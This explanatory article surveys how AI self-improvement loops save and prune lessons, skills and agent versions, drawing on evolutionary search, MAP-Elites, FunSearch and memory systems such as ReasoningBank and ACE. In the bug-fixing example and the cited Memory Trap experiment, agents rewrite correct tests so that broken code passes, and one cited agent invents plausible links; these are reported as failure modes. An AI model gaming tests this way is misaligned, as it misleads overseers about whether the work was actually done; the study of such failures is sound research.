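# Self-improvement loops that save successful strategies and prune failures: how they are designed and where they break down

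## The parts of a self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop is a procedure in which an AI agent tests variations on the way it works, keeps the ones that do well, discards the rest, and starts the next round from what it kept. The agent may keep a sentence of advice, a piece of reusable code, a rewritten copy of its own program or a change to the numbers inside the model. The existing methods all follow much the same cycle. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them along nine design dimensions, including what changes, who proposes the change and what evidence is used to decide whether it stays.

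### Agents, benchmarks and held-out tests

An agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and lets it act in steps through tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. The program is necessary because a language model only turns text into text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. The code, prompts and tools around the model are called the scaffold. Many papers call the same thing a "harness", though some writers use that word only for the code that calls the model and carries out its tool calls.

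Many loops use a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed while its memory or scaffold changes. These changes can still have a large effect. Hugging Face notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different to use because their scaffolds are designed differently.

The loop needs an evaluator to tell good changes from bad ones. The evaluator scores each candidate, and it can be a test suite, a simulator, a judging model or a person. Researchers often score candidates on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark for bug fixing. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent receives a real issue from a popular Python project, and its repair passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the tests that already worked still do. Agents vary from one attempt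 to the next, so a single pass is weak evidence. An agent that solves a task three times in four will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time.

A benchmark used to select candidates within a loop cannot also fairly measure the final result. If a loop generates twenty candidates and keeps the one that scores best on ten tasks, that score partly reflects luck and the quirks of those tasks. Experimenters therefore set aside a held-out test made up of tasks that the loop never used to choose what to keep. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of loop around frozen models this way, scoring each loop's final product 8 or 16 times on the held-out tasks because one score was too noisy to rank methods by.

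### Vary, evaluate, admit, prune, reuse

Descriptions of the loop differ mainly in how finely they cut it. Zhou and colleagues write one round as three functions, which generate a candidate, collect feedback on it and determine what the next system retains. Retention covers several decisions, though. A designer has to settle when a new item gets in, when an old one goes out, and which survivor the next round builds on. Giving each decision its own step makes five steps in all:

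```
store ← {starting agent};  base ← starting agent;  log ← empty

for each round:
    candidates ← VARY(base, practice tasks, log)
    for each candidate c:
        evidence ← EVALUATE(c, practice tasks)
        log ← log + evidence
        if ADMIT(c, evidence, store):
            store ← store + c
    store ← PRUNE(store, log)
    base  ← REUSE(store)

final score ← EVALUATE(base, held-out tasks)
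```

Variation produces candidates from the current base, some practice tasks and the log of earlier attempts. A candidate can come from a fresh attempt at a task or from an edit to something already in the store. Either the agent or a separate model may write it.

Evaluation produces a score for each candidate and usually a transcript of what the agent did, including its tool calls and error messages. GEPA, a method that evolves an agent's instructions, uses the scores to compare candidates and the detailed feedback to write the next revision.

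Admission takes the candidate, the evidence and the present store, and returns a store with or without the newcomer. The condition that a candidate must meet is the admission rule. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) formalises a simple one, keep-if-better. The loop runs each of K candidates and the current version on the same n tasks, writes r = 1 for a success and r = 0 for a failure, and computes candidate k's estimated gain:

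Δ̂ₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r(candidate k, task i) − r(current version, task i) ]

It accepts the candidate with the largest estimated gain, provided that gain is above zero. Other methods, such as ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice, and A-MEM, which files notes on past interactions, add new entries without separately testing performance, according to Zhou and colleagues.

Pruning uses the log to shrink the store, either by deleting items or by barring them from further use. It is needed because admission judges each item only once, on the evidence available at the time, while the tasks and the model keep changing. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) gives examples from rules saved for coding agents. One rule told the agents to assume that a job takes one to five minutes, after they had repeatedly predicted hours for quick mechanical work. The paper tests whether fixes still change anything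 by replaying five old failures with and without them, on current and older models.

In the reuse step, what survives becomes the starting point for the next round. A loop that stores lessons loads the ones that seem relevant, while a loop that stores whole agents, in what researchers call an archive, picks one to modify. A lineage is a chain of agents, each a modification of the one before, and a clade is an agent together with all its descendants. Selection pressure is how strongly the choice of which agent to modify favours high scorers. Too much can cause diversity loss, a shrinking range of distinct approaches.

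High selection pressure can also discard stepping stones, which are candidates with modest scores that later lead to better ones. Zhou and colleagues illustrate a similar danger in admission rules with an agent whose web searches keep failing for reasons its logs do not show. The agent edits its logging code to record the details of each request, but the searches still fail and the score does not change. On the next run, the new logs reveal a date format that the search tool rejects, and the agent fixes it. A keep-if-better rule would have kept the logging edit out of the store because the edit did not raise the score when it was made.

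### Three rounds of a bug-fixing agent

Suppose an agent repairs bugs in a Python project. Its model is frozen, its store holds written lessons, and its evaluator uses the project's test suite to check the agent's fixes for ten bugs per round. The admission rule keeps a new lesson only if it improves the results.

The agent solves five of the ten bugs in round one. It solves two more on fresh attempts, both times after first writing a small test that reproduced the reported failure. It then drafts a lesson that says to reproduce the bug with a failing test before changing the code. With the lesson loaded, it solves seven of the ten, so the lesson goes into the store.

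In round two, the agent gets ten new bugs and solves six. In two of the remaining four, the code is correct, but a developer changed a function on purpose and forgot to update its test. The agent corrects both tests, the suite passes, and it drafts another lesson: when a test fails after a recent change, update the test to match the code. The score rises to eight, so the lesson passes the admission rule. Every step worked as designed. The advice was right both times, but its wording covers far more than those two cases, and no task in the batch paired a correct test with faulty new code.

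For three of the bugs in round three, the agent rewrites correct tests to agree with the broken code, and the suite passes. This is a small case of reward exploitation, in which the agent gets a higher score without doing what the score should measure. A customer complains, and a developer changes the evaluator so that it runs copies of the tests that the agent cannot edit. The score drops to five. The pruning step then reruns the batch, leaving out one lesson at a time. The agent solves four bugs without the advice to reproduce the bug and eight without the advice to update tests, so the pruning step removes the advice to update tests. The agent may later propose a narrower version, such as one that applies only when a developer's note announces the change in behaviour.

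*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports an experiment very close to this story. After ten sessions of repairing stale tests, an agent had a note in memory to fix the test and leave the source file untouched. It was then given a correct test for a faulty function. The function should have flagged a transaction for review on any one sign of fraud, but it did so only when every sign was present. File permissions prevented the agent from fixing the function directly. With the note in memory, the agent rewrote the test to accept the faulty behaviour in 12 of 12 runs. Without the note, it did so in none of 12, and in one of those runs it reported that it had found the bug and could not fix it.

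How broad a lesson is seems to matter a good deal. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons that agents had written freely after single episodes. Many lessons helped on closely similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and the broad, underspecified ones did the most harm. Narrowing some of the harmful lessons reduced the harm and kept the benefit.

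Protected tests would not have caught everything either. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that about 11% of the repairs that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. In one part of the study, running all of the developers' tests missed half of the 22 wrong repairs. A loop could store the habit behind such a repair with no failure recorded against it.

### What a loop can save

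The agent in the example saved lessons, which are short written generalisations from one or more attempts. A loop can also save skills (reusable procedures in code or instructions), whole agent programs, or new weights. What a loop saves affects how much harm a mistake can do.

| Saved object | Main cost | Undoing a bad one | Reach of a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Extra text for the model to read whenever it loads | Delete the entry | Tasks for which the agent retrieves it |
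| Skill | Writing and testing the procedure | Revise or delete it, then check whatever calls it | Tasks that call it, and skills built on it |
| Agent program | Evaluating every version across many tasks | Go back to an earlier version | Everything that version does, and its descendants |
| Weights | Training | Restore an earlier copy or train again | Potentially anything the model does |

Saved lessons cost little to write, but they add to the cost of every task because the agent reads them each time. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), a memory method cost $188.80 in model calls on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, while an agent that learned nothing cost $43.60. Training a smaller local model on examples cost $24.40. On the web tasks of WebArena-Lite, memory was cheaper, at $32.80 against $59.60 for training. The training figures somewhat understate the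 cost because they leave out running the local model in evaluation. Even so, the results show that saving lessons as text is not always cheaper than training a model's weights.

The options differ more clearly in how easily a change can be undone. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) ranks them as the table does, noting that people can delete an entry, revise a procedure and keep versions of a workflow, while a harmful weight update may call for a checkpoint (a saved copy of earlier weights) or a new training run. Damage is also harder to find in weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a weight edit leaves no record of which fact it overwrote, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that an update may silently spread to unrelated contexts. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents use external stores for reasons like these.

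However, deleting an entry does not undo its effects. In the bug-fixing example, the three rewritten tests stay in the project after the lesson is deleted, as would any lesson the agent had derived from it. Saved content can also drift, changing gradually in ways that no test required. If the content is text or code, a person can at least read these changes.

### Open-endedness and the fixed benchmark

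Some designers want a loop to raise a score and also to keep producing new things, a property called open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer when the artifacts it produces over time are both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact can be anything the system produces, including successive versions of an agent.

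In this definition, an observer studies the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict the artifact at a later time T, with error ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will therefore always meet something harder to predict. The system is learnable if a longer history always lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

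A television showing random noise fails the test for novelty because once the observer has learned that the noise is uniform, there is nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels continues to surprise the observer, but it fails the test for learnability because past channels don't help predict the next. Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be novel and learnable to an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it and a far more knowledgeable being would find nothing new in it.

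A loop with one fixed benchmark partly meets the definition of open-endedness. Its agents are plausibly learnable, because each is usually an edit of an earlier one and the loop's history is a fair guide to what comes next. But novelty runs out. Once an agent solves every task, no candidate can score higher, so a keep-if-better rule admits nothing more. Well before that point, the rule rejects any new behaviour that leaves the score unchanged. Hughes and colleagues argue that POET, a system that evolves simulated terrains alongside the agents that cross them, will similarly level off when the agents can handle every terrain its encoding can describe. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such systems finitely open-ended, meaning open-ended up to some time horizon. *Safety Must Precede the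 Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) accordingly places agents with memory and self-evolving agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones.

### Getting better at tasks and getting better at improving

A loop can raise an agent's scores for many rounds without getting better at raising them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) uses the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the bug-fixing example, the improver includes the instructions for drafting lessons, the admission rule and the pruning procedure. The developer altered the evaluator by hand, but the agent changed no part of the improver. It fixed more bugs but still looked for new lessons in the same way.

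Suppose the agent now rewrites its drafting instructions so that every lesson must state when it applies. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about, and this change does. Showing that the new instructions are better requires a separate comparison, which *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) formalizes. If J measures performance, a learner L has improved at its tasks when its updated version L′ satisfies J(L′) > J(L). To compare an old improvement procedure P with a new one P′, the experimenter applies each to the same starting learner L₀ with the same resources and checks whether J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). A more demanding test is whether the improved procedure is also better at improving itself.

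These abilities can overlap. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own program, so an agent that is better at editing code is also better at modifying itself. The rules for keeping and choosing versions can still stay fixed.

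## What the designs borrow from evolution and open-ended search

Most of these loops' rules for keeping and choosing candidates come from evolutionary computation, which develops programs, designs and robot controllers through repeated variation and selection. Researchers in that field found that a search can miss its goal if it always chooses the highest-scoring candidates.

### Why keeping only the best can fail

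A search with a keep-if-better rule stops improving once no single change raises the score. It may then be stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than any near it but much worse than the best one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use a Chinese finger trap as an example. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, because you first have to push them together. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

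They tested this with a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. An evolutionary algorithm bred the small neural networks that steered the robot, scoring each by how close to the goal the robot finished. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal. A robot that drove into one scored well, while a robot that started along the longer route, the only one to the goal, scored badly.

Lehman and Stanley then took away the score and rewarded novelty instead. They described each robot's behaviour by its final position x and calculated

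novelty(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared. A robot that stopped in a crowded corner got a low value. One that stopped where no robot had been before got a high value and was likely to become a parent. The program checked for the goal only to know when to stop.

On the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the score-driven search. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the score-driven search in 3. Picking parents at random succeeded in 4 runs, so picking them by score worked no better than chance.

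Novelty search does poorly when there are endless ways to be new without being useful. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the score-driven search. Its success also depends on how behaviour is described. When they described each robot by its distance from the goal instead of its position, robots in quite different places looked alike, and the success rate on the walled maze fell to 11 of 40. A language-model agent is probably more like the robots in the open maze than those in the walled one, since it can keep producing new but useless text. That is a reason to keep using the score and to limit which candidates compete with each other.

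### MAP-Elites: one winner per cell

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple way to do this. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. The user chooses a score and a few descriptors, which are measurable features of a candidate. For a robot, the score could be speed and the descriptors height and weight.
2. The user divides each descriptor's range into intervals, so that together they form a grid of cells.
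3. The algorithm generates some random candidates, measures them and places each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
5. It measures the copy. The copy takes its cell if the cell is empty or if it outscores the occupant. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget runs out. Suppose the candidates are versions of the bug-fixing agent, and the score is how many of ten bugs a version fixes. The descriptors are how many files it reads before editing and whether it runs the tests before submitting. Three of the four cells are full:

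| | Submits without running tests | Runs tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Reads few files | 6 | 7 |
| Reads many files | 5 | empty |

A new version reads many files and runs the tests, but it fixes only two bugs because it keeps running out of time. A keep-if-better rule would reject it, but MAP-Elites saves it because the cell for versions that read many files and run the tests is empty. The next version reads few files, runs the tests and fixes six bugs. MAP-Elites discards it because a version that fixes seven already holds its cell.

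All four saved versions are now equally likely to be the next parent. Suppose the algorithm picks the one that fixes two bugs and changes it to read only the files named in the error message. The new version reads few files, finishes in time and fixes nine bugs, so it replaces the version that fixes seven. The poor version, which survived because it had no competitor, was a stepping stone to this better one.

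Mouret and Clune saw something similar when they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. Their descriptors were a network's connection cost and how modular it was. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for score, using the same number of evaluations. The ancestors of four randomly chosen winners had often crossed many regions of the grid. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary.

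The method also needs a large number of evaluations, as Mouret (2018) notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Evaluating a tiny network takes almost no time, but evaluating an agent can mean running it on dozens of tasks. The grid also protects only the differences that someone chose to measure. A stepping stone that is unusual in some other way is kept only if it outscores the other candidates in its cell.

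### Saved states and growing tasks

Go-Explore applies the same idea to places an agent has reached. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier game-playing agents explored badly because they lost track of promising areas and took random actions on the way back to them. Go-Explore groups similar game screens into cells and stores the best route to each. It restores a saved state before exploring further. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, it led to agents with a mean score of 43,791, while the previous best was 11,618. This version needs a simulator that can restore an earlier state exactly. A coding agent can usually do the same with a copy of a project, but it can't restore a live website to an earlier state.

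*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) changes the tasks as well. It starts with flat ground and one two-legged walker. The algorithm alters existing terrains to make new ones and adds a new terrain only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out terrains that are too hard or too easy. Each walker trains on its own terrain. POET periodically tests the walkers on each other's terrains and replaces a terrain's walker if another does better there.

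Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on three difficult terrains that POET had solved, without the easier obstacles that POET's walkers had trained on first. The best scores in five attempts at each terrain were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers had scored above 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling over.

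### From random changes to language models

The island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. If one group settles on a mediocre approach, the others may still be exploring different ones. The model doesn't require descriptors or new tasks.

Traditionally, all these methods made random changes. These work tolerably well on the numbers inside a small neural network but badly on code, because most of them break the program. Researchers who evolved programs had to design the permitted changes by hand for each kind of problem.

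Evolution through Large Models used language models trained on code to make the mutations, according to Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. Its test problem was to write code that builds two-dimensional virtual robots, which had to travel as far as possible over simulated ground. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, credit it with first showing that a language model and an automatic scorer can form a self-improvement loop.

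FunSearch applied evolutionary search to open problems in mathematics. A person supplies the evaluator and a program skeleton, and a frozen model rewrites only the function that makes the key decisions. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. The evolved function ranks the points, and the fixed skeleton adds them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. This took around a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

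*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents an evolutionary coding agent of the same name that can change whole codebases. Google DeepMind (2025) says the agent uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one to make fewer, better suggestions. The general design does not depend on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source, island-based system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

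### How a program database chooses examples

In these systems, the database stores earlier programs and determines which ones the model sees and therefore builds on. FunSearch selects these programs in several steps.

FunSearch first picks an island uniformly at random. Within each island, it clusters programs that have the same score on every test input. A program that scores 10 and 2 on two inputs goes into a different cluster from one that scores 6 and 6, even though their averages are the same. FunSearch picks a cluster before it picks a program, so a cluster of a hundred programs is no more likely to supply an example than a cluster of one with the same average score.

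It draws cluster i, with overall score sᵢ, with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature T sets the selection pressure. If two clusters have scores of 10 and 8, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at T = 2, and about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills with programs, then resets it to its starting value, so each island alternates between broad and narrow search. Within the chosen cluster, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

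FunSearch usually gives the model two programs, sorted by score and labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by only the heading of version 2, which the model has to complete. Two examples worked better than one, and further examples added little. FunSearch adds any new program that runs and gives a valid answer to the same island as its parents, whether or not it improves on them. It prunes later and much more coarsely, emptying the worse half of the islands every four hours and restarting each with the best program from a surviving island.

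AlphaEvolve similarly has a program database and what Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* calls a prompt sampler, which selects and formats the examples. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the model receives some of the better-performing programs and mutates them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database can use islands or MAP-Elites, balancing the score against variety in features such as program length and complexity. Only top-ranked correct programs enter the database, a stricter rule than FunSearch's.

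### How far the analogy with evolution goes

Mutations in DNA are random with respect to what the organism needs, whereas a language model can read the code, look at a failure and propose a repair. Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* gives this ability as the reason its evolution tool is practical at all. Biological crossing also copies stretches of DNA without any diagnosis, but the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can show an agent that failed a task the transcript of an agent from another lineage that solved it. The failing agent then works out what the other did differently and writes a version of that into its own code.

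The changes are only as directed as the model's information allows, though. FunSearch gives its model two programs but no explanation of what went wrong, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the model mainly as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain a good idea. Even well-informed edits often fail, so Imbue retests each new version on the failures that prompted the change and drops it if it fixes none of them. Imbue reports that this has frequently made the search more than ten times as efficient.

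Inheritance also differs, because a loop can pass on whatever the agent wrote down, while what an animal learns in its lifetime does not enter its genes. This resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire. Imbue's tool keeps a log of past changes and their effects on the score, and shows the model the entries from related versions. A discovery can then spread beyond the direct descendants of the version where it first appeared, though this somewhat reduces variety.

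An agent can also decide how many variants to try. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a mathematical model to see how much difference inheritance and search make to speed. In each generation, every member of a large population picks one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and those who picked the wrong one leave no offspring. Since everyone faces the same outcome, a lineage that always makes one choice will eventually die out. A lineage grows fastest when the share f of its members picking the first action equals p. Any other share costs it growth, by the amount

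R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Then the environment changes, and p rises from 0.40 to 0.60. One member in 10,000 already has the new best behavior, and the rest still have the old one.

- **Darwinian:** nobody changes. The better-adapted lineage slowly outgrows the other.
- **Lamarckian:** the maladapted lineage also learns, closing a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour in each generation, and its offspring inherit the result.
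- **Agent-directed:** before learning, the maladapted lineage tries n variants and an evaluator keeps the best. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ.

If U\* is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent-directed rule is

new gap = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU\*) × old gap

Lo and Zhao set λ at 0.10 and ρ at 0.5 and ran 200,000 simulations. The table gives the average number of generations until the lost growth falls to a given share of its initial value.

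| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare lineage to become common. By the model's formula, making that lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. With these probabilities, if learning closes less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population adapts more slowly than the Darwinian one, because partial learning weakens the advantage that selection acts on.

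The assumptions favour the agent. The model has no mutation, so Darwinian evolution can only spread behaviour that already exists. Every variant moves in the right direction, which is far from true of a language model's edits, and the evaluator always identifies the best one. Behaviour is also a single number with no dead ends between the old value and the new, so nothing in the model is deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. The results therefore bear on how fast a loop can improve when the score is a good guide, but not on whether it needs an archive when the score is misleading.

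The model is more useful for choosing n, the number of variants per generation. Each extra variant speeds up adaptation, but by less than the one before. With ρ at 0.5, no number of variants can close more than half the gap before learning. If only speed matters, the agent should run as many variants as it can. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents searched in parallel and reached a solution in 88 hours. If cost matters, the best number can be small. With the settings above, the total cost is lowest with one variant per generation when a variant costs as much as a round of learning, and with three when it costs a tenth as much. A cost-minimising agent should also try fewer variants on harder problems, since each achieves less.

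Lo and Zhao also model an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches this target as quickly as it would the right one, and adding variants speeds up the approach. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the best value is 0.60, the agent's lost growth levels off at about 6% of its starting value. In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error because it acts on actual survival, but each halving of the remaining loss takes around 68 generations. A loop whose only selection comes from its evaluator lacks this correction.

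## Saving lessons and skills for later tasks

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep many candidate solutions to one problem, but an agent that handles a series of different tasks has to save something it can reuse on later ones. When the model's weights are frozen, a saved item can affect a later task only if the agent reads it in its prompt or runs it as code.

### Early designs

*Reflexion* (2023) presents one of the first agents to save lessons from its own attempts. After each attempt, the agent turns its score into a short written summary and reads it before trying again. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on the household tasks of ALFWorld by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The gain was 20% on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and up to 11% on the Python exercises of HumanEval. The agent used its summaries to retry the same tasks, so these results don't show whether a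 summary helps with a new task.

The agent in *Voyager* (2023) saved skills as code. It used GPT-4 to explore the video game Minecraft, setting itself tasks and writing programs to carry them out. It revised each program using feedback from running it in the game, then added the program to a library for later use. The agent could also use the library for unfamiliar tasks in a newly generated world.

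*ExpeL* (2023) describes an agent that works through a set of training tasks, writes down general lessons from its successes and failures, and uses them on different tasks. It outperformed agents without the lessons. The lessons all fit into the prompt, but the developers expected that an agent that kept learning would need a way to retrieve only some of them.

### One lesson from attempt to reuse

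A prompt can hold ten or twenty lessons, but not thousands. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of lessons that can keep growing because the agent reads only a few at a time. Suppose a shop owner asks a web agent for the shop's most-searched terms. The agent copies the first five rows from the list of searches, but the list is sorted alphabetically rather than by number of searches.

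1. **Judging.** The model that ran the agent now reads the request, the transcript and the final page, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no correct answer to compare with. Here it notices that the agent never sorted the list, and labels the attempt a failure.
2. **Extraction.** The model writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. For a failure, its instructions ask what went wrong and how to prevent it. One item might have the title "Sort before reporting the top entries" and advise the agent to check which column a list is sorted by.
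3. **Storage.** The system appends the items to a file, together with the request and the transcript. It also computes an embedding of the request, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does not test the new items or merge them with old ones.
4. **Retrieval.** The shop owner later asks which customers placed the most orders. The system compares the embedding of this request with those of all earlier requests, picks the closest one and copies its items into the agent's prompt.
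5. **Reuse.** The prompt tells the agent to consider at each step whether an item applies. This time the agent sorts the table first. The new attempt then goes through the same steps.

The system chooses which lessons to retrieve by comparing the new request with past requests, so it can miss useful lessons. The advice about sorting would also help with a question about stock levels, but the agent will not receive it if the system rates another past request as more similar.

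The judge can also be wrong. Its verdicts were correct only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% and found similar results across that range, although perfect labels worked best.

On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. A system that saved whole transcripts reached 42.1%, and one that saved workflows from successful attempts reached 44.1%. With two other models, ReasoningBank added 7.2 and 4.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%. The agents also needed fewer steps, mostly because they took a more direct route on the tasks they solved.

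Several attempts at a task can give better lessons than one. In a variant of the method, the agent tries each task five times and the model compares the transcripts before writing any items. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on WebArena by another three points, to 51.8%, but required several times as many attempts.

### ACE: a playbook built from small edits

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that instead keeps its growing store of lessons in one long playbook and relies on the model to find the relevant entries. ACE divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the transcript and works out the lessons, in several rounds if necessary. The Curator turns those lessons into short new entries.

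Each entry in the playbook has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counters for how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code, not a language model, adds new entries and updates the counters. The system removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Since no model rewrites the whole playbook, an edit to one entry cannot accidentally erase the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps such as email. Averaged over the benchmark's measures, the basic agent scored 42.4%. Putting solved examples in the prompt raised this to 46.0%, and instructions written by GEPA raised it to 46.4%. ACE reached 59.4% when the Reflector was given correct answers to the training tasks, and 57.2% when it was given only the results of running the agent's code. All three roles used the same model, so no stronger model contributed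 advice to the playbook.

Most of the gain did not depend on ACE's more elaborate parts. A version with no Reflector and only one pass through the training tasks still scored 55.1%. ACE also needed fewer practice attempts in training than GEPA, 357 instead of 1,434. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that also evolving the procedure that builds the context took 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE.

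ACE depends on good feedback. On FiNER, which asks a model to label items in financial documents, the model's accuracy was 70.7% without a playbook. ACE raised it to 78.3% with correct answers to learn from, but only to 71.1% without them. When ACE learned during the test itself and had no correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

The gains do not carry over reliably to other benchmarks either. EvoMemBench tests memory methods on four sets of 50 tool-use tasks. With the same model, ReasoningBank solved 68.5% of the tasks, ACE solved 43.0%, and an agent with no memory solved 45.0%. ACE did worst on the tasks about trading bots, where it solved 14% and the agent with no memory solved 54%.

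### What failures are worth

An agent can repeat what succeeded, but after a failure it has to work out what to do instead. Ouyang and colleagues tested lessons from both on WebArena's shopping tasks. Their agent solved 39.0% of the tasks with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Adding the lessons from failures gained about six tasks. They also added failures to the system that saves workflows, which is designed to treat every saved workflow as worth copying, and its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

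*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (November 2026) separates the two kinds of lesson more carefully. An agent often does some things well in a failed attempt and some badly in a successful one, so the researchers had a model look for both in every transcript and put the lessons into separate pools of at most ten each. The agent read all the lessons in the pools it was allowed to use, with no retrieval step.

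The tasks came from TRAJECT-Bench, in which a user makes several loosely worded requests at once and the agent has to find the right tools among dozens or hundreds. The researchers created four imaginary users with 200 tasks each and updated the pools after every 20 tasks. They excluded each user's first 20 tasks, which the agent did without memory, leaving 720 attempts per condition. GPT-5.5 ran the agent and wrote the lessons, and a different model graded the answers.

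| Lessons available | Needed tools found | Relevant calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct answers | Tokens per task, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% | 70,400 |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% | 153,600 |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% | 131,700 |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% | 162,300 |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, while lessons from successes made it work more efficiently. One user wanted a fact about the number 42, some links on diversity and inclusion, and a definition of "excellent". Without memory, the agent made one broad search for tools, found only a dictionary and invented plausible links. With both kinds of lessons, it searched separately for each item and found tools for all three.

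All three kinds of memory produced significantly more correct answers than no memory, but the differences among them were not significant. The agent with both pools could read up to twice as many lessons as the others, which may account for part of its small lead. That agent used 2.3 times as many tokens as the agent without memory, so someone concerned with cost might reasonably save only the successes.

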